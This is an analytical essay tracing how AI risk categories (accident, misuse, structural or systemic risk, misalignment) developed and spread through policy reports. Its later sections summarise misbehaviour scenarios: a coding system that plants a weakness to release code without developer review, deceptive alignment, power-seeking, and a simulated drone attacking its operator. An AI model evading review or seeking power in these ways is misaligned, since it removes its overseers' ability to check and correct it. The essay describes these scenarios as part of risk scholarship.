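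Some cases in the 2026 edition would have been classified differently under the 2019 split. In their discussion of reliability, Bengio and colleagues included groups of AI agents that fail to manage a shared resource because what benefits each agent conflicts with what benefits the group. Economists call this a problem of incentives, and each agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked. It meets the 2019 test for structural risk, except that the parties under pressure are machines.

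The malicious use category has similar exceptions. Its section on manipulation partly concerns harm that nobody intends. Several studies have found that companion apps and other products optimised for user engagement can make users psychologically dependent. Commercial incentives explain much of this, since companies and their competitors all want customers to return. The harm might count as unethical use in the broad 2019 sense, but it isn't malicious. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

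### How systemic risk differs from structural risk

The 2026 edition defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This definition depends on how widely the technology is used, whereas the 2019 idea of structural risk depended on incentives and on whether the danger would remain if any one party behaved differently.

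Systemic risk and structural risk often cover the same cases. Bengio's 2025 edition lists six systemic risks: disruption of the labour market, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had attributed three of these (the replacement of workers, monopoly and the erosion of privacy) to structural mechanisms. Job losses fit both definitions well, because an employer who refuses to automate may lose business to one who automates.

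Other risks fit only the newer definition. A developer that trains its model on copyrighted books could reduce infringement by buying licences, even if its competitors kept infringing. Some privacy risks are ordinary leaks, in which a system reveals personal information from its training data. The 2025 edition also warns that hospitals and banks might all depend on a few AI systems, so one bug would disrupt many of them at once. In 2019 terms, that is an accident made much larger by a structural condition.

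The 2026 edition has only two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The second includes the weakening of critical thinking when people rely on AI tools, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Both could be widespread even if competition gave nobody a reason to accept them. But the group also includes part of what the writers called "passive" loss of control, where society comes to depend on AI for its decisions. This is the same gradual handover that the British civil servants had described, and competition could drive it.

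Military competition between states, the best-known example of structural risk, is largely missing from the three groups. The interim report left autonomous weapons to other forums. The 2026 edition discusses whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but places the question under malicious use, in a discussion of criminals and hackers. Jeffrey Ding had used an advantage for attackers as his example of structural risk in 2019.

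The third group also leaves out the pressure on AI developers. In the interim report, competitive incentives to release products quickly are a cross-cutting risk factor, as in the British paper. Bengio and colleagues treated the pressure to put speed before safety as an institutional challenge and discussed it in the chapter on managing risk. "Systemic risks" thus corresponds roughly to one half of the 2019 idea, how AI changes society, without its military examples. *Future Proof* had narrowed the idea in the same way in 2021 but still called the category structural.

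In 2018 Dafoe used "systemic" for what he and Zwetsloot later called structural. The EU uses the word differently. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out, the final AI Act applies "systemic risk" to large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A 2025 code of practice for the companies that make these models lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of these would count as malicious uses or malfunctions in the international report, so the term has almost opposite meanings in the two documents.

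### Was there a link to the 2019 article?

The 2026 edition does not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, or anyone else, where it defines the three groups. The summaries of the two earlier editions do not either.

The people involved do overlap. Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked in 2019, belonged to the writing group of the 2025 edition. Dafoe, Garfinkel, Miles Brundage, Helen Toner and Jess Whittlestone informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and GovAI commented on both editions. Neither Dafoe nor Zwetsloot is a listed author of any edition. The risk categories were in place by May 2024, so they did not come from the 2026 reviewers, and Garfinkel's role in 2025 doesn't show that he chose them.

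Other sources are just as plausible. Brundage and colleagues used the phrase "malicious use" in the title of their 2018 paper, and Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika used it for one of the four categories in their 2023 paper. Mazeika was also in the writing group of the 2025 edition. Karnofsky's 2016 list is closer to the report's groups than the Lawfare article is, because his third class also covered the consequences of wide adoption. The report's scheme has the same shape as the 2019 split, but nothing in the published editions shows that it was derived from it.

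Governments have since begun to repeat the groups. The Australian government's short summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, states that AI systems can "be used maliciously", can malfunction and pose systemic risks. NIST had already used the groups in the guide to generative AI that it added to its framework in July 2024. The guide lists 12 risks, and in a footnote NIST suggests sorting them into technical risks or malfunctions, misuse by people, and societal or systemic risks. NIST named the international report as the source of this grouping.

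## Why did it suit policy audiences?

Governments did not use the three-way split in their own documents, but some of their advisers used it, or at least its accident and misuse categories. Several features of the scheme probably made it convenient for people writing for officials. It may instead have spread simply because the people who devised it, their funders and their students used it wherever they went.

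### Safety and security were already separate jobs

Governments generally use "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm and "security" to mean preventing deliberate harm, and they give each its own laws, agencies and experts. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and pilots, while the Transportation Security Administration searches passengers for weapons. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, but the FBI takes over if the attorney general concludes that somebody may have brought a plane down on purpose.

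Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes also distinguish between accident and misuse. Biosafety means keeping a pathogen from escaping by mistake, with sealed cabinets, air filters and training. Biosecurity means keeping people from stealing it or releasing it on purpose. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on cooperation in AI policy, describes how scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set standards for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Fear of new infectious diseases was one reason for the meeting. The United States tightened its rules on who may possess dangerous pathogens after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must now have both a biosafety plan and a security plan.

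Officials from any of these bodies could recognise accident and misuse without knowing anything about machine learning, and would know which colleagues to call. Advice on AI also borrowed the methods of safety and security agencies, which suggests that this match was part of the appeal. Arnold and Toner wanted companies to share information about near misses, as airlines do. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI papers before publication, which biologists had tried. In 2011, for example, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, then dropped its objection a few months later.

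Richard Danzig used the distinction between accident and misuse in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He reminded the armed forces that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and he wanted them to shift some of their effort from preparing for malice to planning for mistakes.

The accident category matches the work of people who study accidents less closely than it seems to, because they rarely stop at the last thing that went wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reconsiders the Patriot missile battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which lost precision when the system ran continuously for a long time. The article instead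 focuses on how armies buy and develop software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, draws on the same tradition. Safety engineers look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a future loss, and prefer designs that remove them altogether.

A safety engineer would use "accident" for much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure, so their definitions suited generalists better than specialists. The definitions' appeal to generalists can't explain why governments left accident and misuse out of their own texts. An agency that already had a safety law could apply it to AI, as the European Commission largely did.

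### Security scholars already worried about structure

Scholars of war have long studied the security dilemma, in which countries that want only to defend themselves end up threatening each other. One country builds missiles for protection. Its rival can't be sure of the reason and builds more, and both end up poorer and no safer. The dilemma can lead to an arms race like this one, or to crisis escalation, which is quicker. In the Lawfare article's nuclear scenario, for example, a government that expects an attack may strike first.

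Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied this reasoning to AI and borrowed some of its vocabulary, including "cybersecurity dilemma", which was also the title of a 2017 book by Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow of CSET. Their example from 1914 had also reached defence readers eight months earlier, when Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) reported Danzig's use of the start of the First World War to show how a complex technological system can run out of control when its operators only partly understand it.

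A security reader could accept the structural perspective without learning a new theory. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), for example, describes a structural cause of accidents in terms familiar to the security field, without needing the 2019 vocabulary. It argues that military competition over AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but warns that countries which believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, whose accidents could escalate a conflict.

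The research that followed fits this explanation. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, found little work on how structural risk from AI operates, except on strategic weapons and deterrence and on rapid social change. Deterrence scholars already had a theory before AI became a concern.

They also had a precedent for persuading governments. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed missile defences because they reasoned that such defences give the other side a motive to build more missiles. According to Stix and Maas, the group agreed on concrete goals, stayed in contact with Soviet scientists and changed the minds of key American officials, which helped make possible the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

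Officials were already familiar with dangers such as escalation. This probably helped them accept structural risk as a category when an adviser presented it, and gave them little reason to use the term themselves. The American security commission, for example, wrote about escalation at length without calling it structural risk.

### The split needs no forecast

When Karnofsky sorted AI risks into categories in 2016, he also forecast at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of the time. An official who found the forecast absurd had little reason to consider the categories.

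A month later Amodei and colleagues discussed accidents without relying on any such prediction. They thought talk of superintelligent agents with the wrong goals wasn't needed for a useful discussion and could make it needlessly speculative, so they described practical problems in current machine learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't offer a date for very powerful AI either. Someone who expects it within five years and someone who thinks it impossible can use the same three headings. Belfield used them for both the near term and the long term, giving each a row in his table.

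Helen Toner's interview with Corr shows what this allows. Under unintended outcomes, she began with lending software that discriminates and self-driving cars that crash. She expected more serious failures of this kind in the medium term and, for the long term, mentioned some scientists' fear that AI systems might hoard resources or deceive the people who built them. A reader who found the later risks far-fetched could still learn from the earlier ones.

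Stix and Maas wanted researchers on present harms and distant ones to work together, and they borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", to explain why this can work. In such an agreement, people settle a practical question without resolving their deeper disagreement, as in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical matter is urgent. Stix and Maas worried that policymakers would otherwise see a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They gave the example of nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left behind a caricature of the subject.

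The split suited policy audiences who had joint policies in mind because agreeing on categories is much easier than agreeing on a policy. Two people can accept "accident" as a category and still disagree completely about whether to spend money preventing accidents with cars or with superintelligence.

Some later writers for the same audience wanted to separate risks by scale, which the split had not done. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) because they thought confusion over categories was hampering policymakers. They thought arguments about present bias and human extinction were drawing attention away from the dangers in between. They ranked crises by how far they exceed a state's ability to respond, set existential risk apart, and concentrated on catastrophes. They pointed out that many of these were variants of threats the US government already treated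 as priorities, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse. Because the split is neutral about scale and timing, it helps a mixed group start a conversation, but it doesn't help a defence official decide which risks are large enough to plan for.

### "Accident" as a chosen word

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 October 2017, Sharkey proposed that people concerned with AI safety talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents".

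Sharkey complained that people used "AI risk" loosely. It could mean any danger from AI, but many organisations used it to mean a catastrophic accident with a very powerful system. Newcomers heard the phrase, thought of killer robots and dismissed it as science fiction. Sceptics rejected "AI risk" even though they worried about smaller failures.

Sharkey thought "accident" avoided both problems because it implies that nobody meant any harm, and because examples already existed, such as racist algorithms and the stock market crash of May 2010. More serious accidents fit on the same scale, from a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner up to a superintelligent machine with a badly written goal. People would disagree only about how far up the scale to worry. Sharkey expected the change to help most in governments and other hierarchical organisations, where an official who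 brings up human extinction may look foolish. An agenda item on "AI accidents" would include the largest ones by default.

Sharkey also listed three kinds of danger: accidents, deliberate misuse, and harm to society from AI used as intended. The third kind, with mass unemployment as the example, might come from failures to coordinate, which makes it closer to "structure" than Karnofsky's leftover category was. The list appeared 16 months before the Lawfare article.

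One reader, who had got funny looks when mentioning AI risks, liked the phrase "AI accidents" and planned to try it on fellow public policy students. Another objected that the phrase would win people over only by being vague about what they were agreeing to. Since everyone favours preventing accidents, this reader argued, advocates could treat that agreement as support for a much more specific programme, the long-term work on superintelligence associated with Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control very advanced AI. Researchers might say yes while thinking only of self-driving cars. A third commenter feared that money would go to the wrong projects, as when chemists relabelled their work "nanotechnology" to attract grants.

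The critic had a point, because a minister who read about the car crash in *Future Proof* could have agreed that accidents mattered without picturing a global catastrophe. But nobody in the exchange had evidence that either phrase changes minds, although one reader suggested testing them in a survey of AI researchers. There is also no sign that Sharkey's post influenced Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Karnofsky and Amodei had been writing about accidents since 2016, so the word "accident" would probably have reached Washington anyway.

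### One funder, many of the same people

All these explanations assume that readers chose the split because it was useful. It may instead have spread because a few people wrote about it, funded work on it and taught it.

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed grants to Yale in 2017 and Oxford in 2018 for Dafoe's work, as well as grants to OpenAI, to CNAS for Danzig, and to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation. The foundation also paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*. In January 2019, a month before the Lawfare article, it granted $55 million over five years to start CSET, the think tank where Zwetsloot worked. CSET has since named Open Philanthropy as its main funder and put its total funding from 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

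People moved along the same route. Open Philanthropy's account of its grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes how Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers at the foundation, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI, and then became CSET's director of strategy. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes the field as a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, held together by online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members take their ideas with them into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

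This explains well the cases where all three categories are used together. Ding, Belfield and Toner all belonged to the circle or worked closely with it, and *Future Proof* also came from people in it or close to it. Government readers who learned of the split from these sources got it from the people most likely to know it.

The funding doesn't explain why this scheme spread rather than another, however, because the foundation's own staff didn't agree on a vocabulary. Dewey, who ran its AI programme, had divided risks into misalignment and strategic risks. The foundation's account of the CSET grant referred to unintended consequences and deliberate misuse in one place and "accidents or emergent effects" in another. Dafoe himself used several schemes.

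The foundation also had a practical reason to like neutral terms. It observed that few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, which lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and that it would often fund work on more immediate problems. Categories that didn't depend on a forecast let it support people who disagreed with it. The usefulness of the split may therefore have helped the network, which makes the two explanations hard to separate, as they are for the campaign against missile defence, which had both a good argument and well-placed allies.

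### What would separate merit from connections?

If the split spread because it was useful, people with no ties to Oxford, Cambridge or CSET should have adopted it after reading about it, credited it, and kept it when they had alternatives. If it spread through connections, it should be less common among people without those ties, and its use should end when people with them change their minds.

The evidence so far suggests that the full three-part scheme spread more through connections than because it was useful. Its clearest use in advice to a government came from insiders at a think tank that, two years later, sorted risks by stage of development instead. The Cambridge governance course had also dropped the categories by 2023. Accident and misuse alone seem more likely to have caught on because they were useful. Danzig was warning of accidents and sabotage before the Lawfare article appeared,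 and the distinction between safety and security is far older than AI policy. Danzig had funding from Open Philanthropy, though, so his warnings aren't completely independent evidence.

The people who drafted the reports could provide better evidence by saying where they had met the categories and which others they had considered, and early drafts might confirm their accounts. An experiment would help even more. Researchers could give three groups of officials the same 20 risks, sorted by cause for one group, by stage of development for another and by size for the third, then compare how many risks each group remembered and whether the officials could name an agency to deal with each one. If sorting by cause did no better, the fit with official habits would seem much less important.

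### Why structure travelled least

Policy writing took up structure least of the three categories, and mostly in a reduced form. FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports a review of existing risk frameworks. Of these, 76 percent covered failures and limitations of AI systems, 73 percent covered social, economic and environmental harms, and 12 percent covered competitive dynamics. Most frameworks therefore included AI's effects on society, which are one half of the 2019 idea, but left out how competition affects AI.

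Government texts show a similar gap. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover. Security vulnerabilities were among the most common risks. Risks from interactions among several AI systems and the devaluation of human work were among the least common, as was the centralisation of power in a later version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain*. The counts are rough. The researchers checked candidate models against human reviewers on only six documents, and they later withdrew the high count for "governance failure" because the model had misunderstood the term. Most of the documents are American federal proposals.

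One reason for the gap is that structural risks make poor stories. Kilian thought accidents and misuse attract attention because they are vivid and unambiguous, and gave the example of a US Air Force colonel who, in May 2023, described a simulation in which a drone attacked its own operator for getting in the way of its mission. The story spread worldwide before the Air Force explained, a day later, that it had been a thought experiment. A slow loss of trust between two governments would probably get less coverage, even if it really happened.

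Structural risk is also hard to measure, whereas an agency can count crashes and frauds. Kilian admitted that measuring it seems implausible or at best imprecise, and proposed an index of indirect measures, such as how fast AI spreads, how deeply armies and companies integrate it, what policies exist, and how dependent people have become on it. Some of the scores would rest on press reports and expert judgement.

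The most important reason is probably that no one is responsible for structural risk. Existing offices could take on accident and misuse, but an agency can't remove a structural risk by acting against one offender. Shah and colleagues thought such risks often need tailored solutions and new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply, and concentrated their own strategy on misuse and misalignment. Diplomats handle races between states and competition authorities handle monopolies, but no office has the job of slowing a race between companies that all obey the law.

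Open Philanthropy's early preferences only partly explain the split's appeal to policy audiences. In 2016 Karnofsky ranked the third class of risk below accident and misuse. But by January 2019 Open Philanthropy counted arms-race dynamics and hurried first strikes among the most important dangers from advanced AI, and gave this as a reason for funding CSET.

Officials may also have found the message unwelcome, since a defence ministry exists partly to win contests for technological superiority. Danzig told the American military that pursuing such superiority would increase the risk of losing control, and that it would have to work with its opponents to reduce that risk. *Catalyzing Crisis* includes competitive pressure as one item in a long table of safety issues, and Drexel and Withers thought people most underrated the danger of an AI catastrophe that begins in China.

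## Where was misalignment put?

People who worry about existential risk from AI discuss misalignment more than any other cause, yet the three-way split has no heading for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't need one because their definition of accident was broad enough to cover a system with the wrong goals. Some writers who discussed misalignment by name left it inside accident. Others gave it a category of its own, put it first in the list, or set it beside dangers such as war and inequality. The placement matters to officials because it suggests whom to consult and what to try to change.

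### Inside accident

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues gave a technical basis for classing misalignment as a kind of accident when they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, in which case even a perfect learner with unlimited data will do harm. The designer may know the right objective, but checking it often during training may take too many resources. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still learn badly because its data is poor or its model is too simple. Most later writers would call a system with the wrong objective misaligned.

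Amodei and colleagues counted superintelligent agents with the wrong objective as the extreme case of accident. On this view, a superintelligent machine that nobody can stop may have the same fault as a cleaning robot that breaks a vase, and differ mainly in how much damage it can do.

The fault is hard to remove even from the robot. If it is rewarded only for moving a box, it has no incentive to protect anything else in the room. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase but can't list everything a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing any change to the environment, but saw that a simple version would make the robot resist changes made by other people too. They also considered penalizing influence, measured by empowerment, which is roughly the most an observer could learn about what happens next from the agent's actions. An agent with two possible actions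 has at most one bit of empowerment. The penalty would therefore hardly restrain a machine whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes.

Policy writers kept the extreme case of misalignment under accident, as Toner did in her interview with Corr, and as Belfield did with his paper clip example. But "accident" suggests a breakdown, and a system that pursues the wrong objective may be working perfectly. Critics also complained that using the word excuses developers.

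Misalignment can still be classed as accident risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a chapter on "accidental catastrophe" that includes specification failure, one cause of misalignment. There "accidental" means only that nobody intended the harm. A system can carry out its task very well while doing what its designers wanted to avoid, so poor performance needs a separate explanation. A specification fails if optimising it can produce behaviour that violates the human and safety requirements. The score a system optimises doesn't have to reflect everything people value, provided that the system's behaviour meets those requirements.

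*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases and examines aspects of each that the technical framework doesn't adequately address. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by steps in the design of a system, so an official who relied on their list would probably look for a design fault, even if the trouble had begun with an operator's budget or a deadline.

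### A category of its own

On 30 August 2022 the trade publication Homeland Security Today (HSToday) published *Artificial Intelligence, Critical Systems, and the Control Problem* by Mark Bailey and Kyle Kilian. Both were affiliated with the National Intelligence University, a federal institution that educates American intelligence officers. A disclaimer states that their views are not the official position of the university, the Department of Defense or the intelligence community. The article is evidence only of what two people close to the government thought.

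Bailey and Kilian cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe but rearranged their categories. They combined misuse and accidents, kept structural risks, and added "misaligned objectives". They wrote that experts were increasingly voicing concern about misuse by states and criminals, but said less about whether advanced systems would do what people wanted. They thought misalignment could prove equally dangerous or worse.

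Bailey and Kilian's case for a separate category depends on the difference between a system that crashes and one that acts on a misaligned objective, which may do its job in a way nobody wanted. They observed that people usually group the two together, but that each calls for different precautions, and that telling them apart would help governments divide research money between robustness, interpretability and alignment. They stressed that a misaligned system may follow its programming exactly and find a solution its designers never considered. They compared this to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with moves outside human experience.

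Bailey and Kilian illustrated the danger with an AI system that must ensure adequate power for several cities. To keep the supply stable, it might form a subgoal nobody gave it, to capture bulk power from other places. The example draws on Bostrom's argument that capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. They also described an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek and learned to hoard objects so that their opponents couldn't use them.

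Bailey and Kilian were warning about actual plans. The US Army was working on a network to connect its operations, and a federal research programme was developing communications networks that could adapt by themselves. Researchers had proposed releasing learning agents into networks to configure them, detect jamming and stop cyberattacks. Bailey and Kilian thought that many interacting agents could fail in ways that no single agent would, and asked decision makers to consider the risks before letting general AI systems into critical infrastructure.

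Their categories don't separate the cases as clearly as the argument requires. They gave the stock market crash of May 2010 as an example of an accident, but they described misalignment as a system following its instructions exactly, and the trading programs may well have done that. They also wrote in one place that a system might misinterpret the correct objective, and in another that it would pursue its objective accurately and still do harm. In the first case the machine learned badly, and in the second its designers wrote the wrong instruction, so an investigator would look for the error in different places.

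They gave no reason for merging misuse with accident, and a safety regulator and a police force would find the combined category awkward. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists another scheme that combines accidents with misuse and keeps misaligned goals separate. This arrangement makes sense for a writer who mainly wants to draw attention to misalignment, because the familiar risks can all go into one group.

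### A survey by the same authors

Bailey and Kilian separated misuse from accident again within three months. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides risks into misuse, accidents, agential risks and structural risks. Agential risks come from systems that work out their own ways to reach a goal. The paper criticizes national security research on lethal autonomous weapons for dealing almost exclusively with trust, misuse or accidents and neglecting the dangers of goal-directed systems themselves.

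Kilian and colleagues credited the 2019 article for their definition of accidents, which covers failures that one could in principle blame on the system or its developer. That article doesn't mention blame, and the definition is closer to Dafoe's 2020 essay, in which he asks whether developers could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

They then surveyed people from universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence, and online forums on AI alignment. They described 47 possible conditions of a future with advanced AI, such as a fast or slow transition, and asked respondents to rate the likelihood of each and its impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, included these:

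| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse as the dominant risk | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Failures as the dominant risk | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural risk as the dominant risk | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Goal alignment remains unsolved | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| AI systems seek power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Hidden misalignment inside a trained model | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The question about the dominant risk leaves out the agential class. Its definition of "failures" includes the statement that goal alignment "remains the key danger", which puts misalignment back in a broad category of things that go wrong. A separate group of questions covered alignment in more detail, and there power-seeking received an impact score of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for failures in general. An official who saw only the three broad classes would have concluded that misuse had the greatest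 impact.

Structural risk had the lowest scores of the three classes, but the arms race, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have called structural, had one of the highest impact scores in the survey. The survey listed it under race dynamics and described structural risk as subtle changes in society, uncertainty about conflict, easier military escalation and a decline in values. The low scores for structural risk may therefore reflect the wording as much as the respondents' opinions.

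The likelihood scores are not probabilities, although the paper sometimes gives them as percentages. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 0.66 to 20 to 40 years and 0.43 to later. These add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Respondents rated each condition independently, so the scores are better evidence of which ones worried them more. People with only basic knowledge of the subject also gave much more varied answers than the experts.

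Kilian and colleagues combined the ratings into four scenarios. The main danger is misuse if AI develops slowly and countries turn inward, structural risk if technology companies grow more powerful than states, and misaligned goals if many simple agents interact across networks. If an arms race produces a sudden jump in capability, the main dangers are failures, hidden misalignment and power-seeking. Planners can then keep all the categories and ask which future makes each one urgent.

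### At the head of the list

In August 2022 Sam Clarke, who had also worked on the definition of structural risk, posted *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It put misalignment first, under the name "misaligned power-seeking AI". Clarke called the scheme a quick attempt and asked for improvements. It has four branches:

- Misaligned power-seeking AI. Capable agents have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future.
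- AI that worsens other sources of existential risk. It could lock humanity into a bad state, through a lasting totalitarian regime, through competition that gradually erodes what people value, or through a "lame" future in which people fix mediocre values or institutions in place for too long. It could also help to bring about a catastrophe by another technology, such as an engineered pathogen or nuclear weapons.
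- AI that worsens existential risk factors. It could make wars likelier or more severe, or damage the ways in which people produce information and judge claims, so that humanity copes less well with every other danger.
- Conflict between powerful AI systems that causes suffering on an enormous scale. One system might, for example, threaten to create digital people who suffer in order to extort something from an opponent.

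Clarke began with misaligned power-seeking AI because it was the most discussed source of risk, the one people remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The branches are also arranged by how directly AI causes the catastrophe. In the first, AI causes it itself, while in the next two it makes some other danger worse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had instead asked whether a different choice by one person would have prevented a harm.

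Sorting risks by this question spreads the older categories across several branches. Misuse appears wherever somebody uses AI to seize power, build a pathogen or spread propaganda. Competition appears under both the erosion of values and war. Nuclear war belongs to two branches, because it is a source of existential risk if humanity can't recover from it and a risk factor if it is smaller. Accidents have no branch, and a system that does harm without seeking power falls outside the scheme unless it contributes to one of the other dangers. One reader approved of this, because people often wrongly take concerns about AI to include misaligned systems that don't seek power.

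The same reader suggested renaming the group of lasting bad states "long-term AI misuse" and classing dangerous technologies as risk factors. Clarke accepted most of the suggestions, but explained that a pathogen that kills everyone is a source of risk in itself. Under the new name, the erosion of values by competition would have become a kind of misuse, even though nobody in that scenario has to be using AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed the structural perspective for such cases.

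### Beside the other dangers

Dafoe placed misalignment in one of four clusters of extreme risk in *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The clusters were inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; war between great powers; the problems of control, alignment and political order; and the erosion of values by competition. They are close to the list in his 2018 agenda, so he had returned to an arrangement older than the three-way split.

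In this chapter, the control problem is how to make human intentions govern what an advanced AI system does. Alignment is one part of it, building AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the people they serve. Dafoe knew that some readers find out-of-control machines implausible, so he compared the problem to one in politics. Societies have always had to control powerful bodies such as armies, corporations and political parties, and their patchwork of solutions sometimes fails, as in military coups or corporate fraud. He thought the problems of controlling AI and controlling such bodies would merge as AI makes the bodies more capable.

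Later in the chapter he analysed both as what economists call principal-agent problems, in which one party acts on behalf of another that knows less. Examples include Enron's managers misleading investors with complicated accounting and President Kennedy struggling with his military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An AI agent may also be far more intelligent than its principal, who might not know what questions to ask. Dafoe listed remedies that social scientists already study, including oversight, transparency, whistleblowers and representation. AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment, and he wanted governance experts to join them.

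Comparing misaligned AI to a disloyal general gives government readers a reason to care about misalignment without a forecast of superintelligence. The "accident" label had done the same by evoking a car crash. The comparison to a general suits a handbook that set out to define AI governance as a broad field, but it could mislead, because a general has ordinary human motives that other people can guess at.

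The chapter uses the term "structural risk" only under the erosion of values. Dafoe cited the 2019 article there for the danger of a race between developers, and repeated his 2020 argument that competition can erode values besides safety. War between great powers, from which he and Zwetsloot had taken their best structural example, has its own cluster. The chapter has no heading for accident or misuse.

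### What the system knew

By 2025 Dafoe was one of the Google DeepMind authors who gave misalignment its own place while keeping the older terms. Shah and colleagues divided risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They wanted each area to collect harms that call for similar remedies, and decided between the areas mainly by asking who intended the harm and who knew about it:

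- In misuse, the user intends harm and the developer doesn't.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- In structural risk, no person or AI system intends the harm, which builds up slowly enough that people would in principle have time to counteract it.

Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not be enough to prevent a structural harm. This is the counterfactual from the Lawfare article, which Shah and colleagues cited, with AI systems added to the list of agents. Structural harms also take longer to develop than mistakes, which result from a short sequence of outputs.

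The test depends on what it means for a machine to know something, and Shah and colleagues used the word very broadly. They asked whether the reason for a harmful output was present in the system or its training. The system counts as knowing the reason if researchers could in principle predict it from the system's internal activity, even if the system could never put it into words. A joke about death told to someone at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. Software that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned, since part of the model evaluates applicants differently according to their group.

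Misaligned systems can also have long-term goals. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system that writes software is rewarded when its code is put into use. It learns the goal of getting its code used, whether or not the code is good. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a weakness that lets it release code without their review. Shah and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system knows that its goal differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve its own goal. They thought AI systems would very likely develop the planning ability this requires, but were least sure that training would produce undesirable long-term goals.

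Misalignment and mistakes need different remedies. Against misalignment, developers can use AI systems to help people judge outputs that are too hard to check alone, and can train on a wider range of situations. They can also treat the model as an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommended more capable systems, release in stages, and "shields" that check whether an action is safe before the system takes it. They thought ordinary safety engineering would usually prevent severe harm from mistakes, and left mistakes out of the rest of the paper. Their main exceptions were military uses, where competition might lead a government to deploy a system despite the risks, and the accidental invention of dangerous technology.

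Accident thus lost most of its importance in this scheme, because its gravest form was now classed as misalignment and the rest as a kind of error that engineers already knew how to manage. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, part of a teaching text from a French AI safety centre, divides the subject into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, with no heading for accident. It adds that the future will probably involve a mixture. Shah and colleagues likewise insisted that their areas were not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave things out. One omission is harm that the developer intends, since the definitions of both misuse and misalignment require acting against the developer's intentions.

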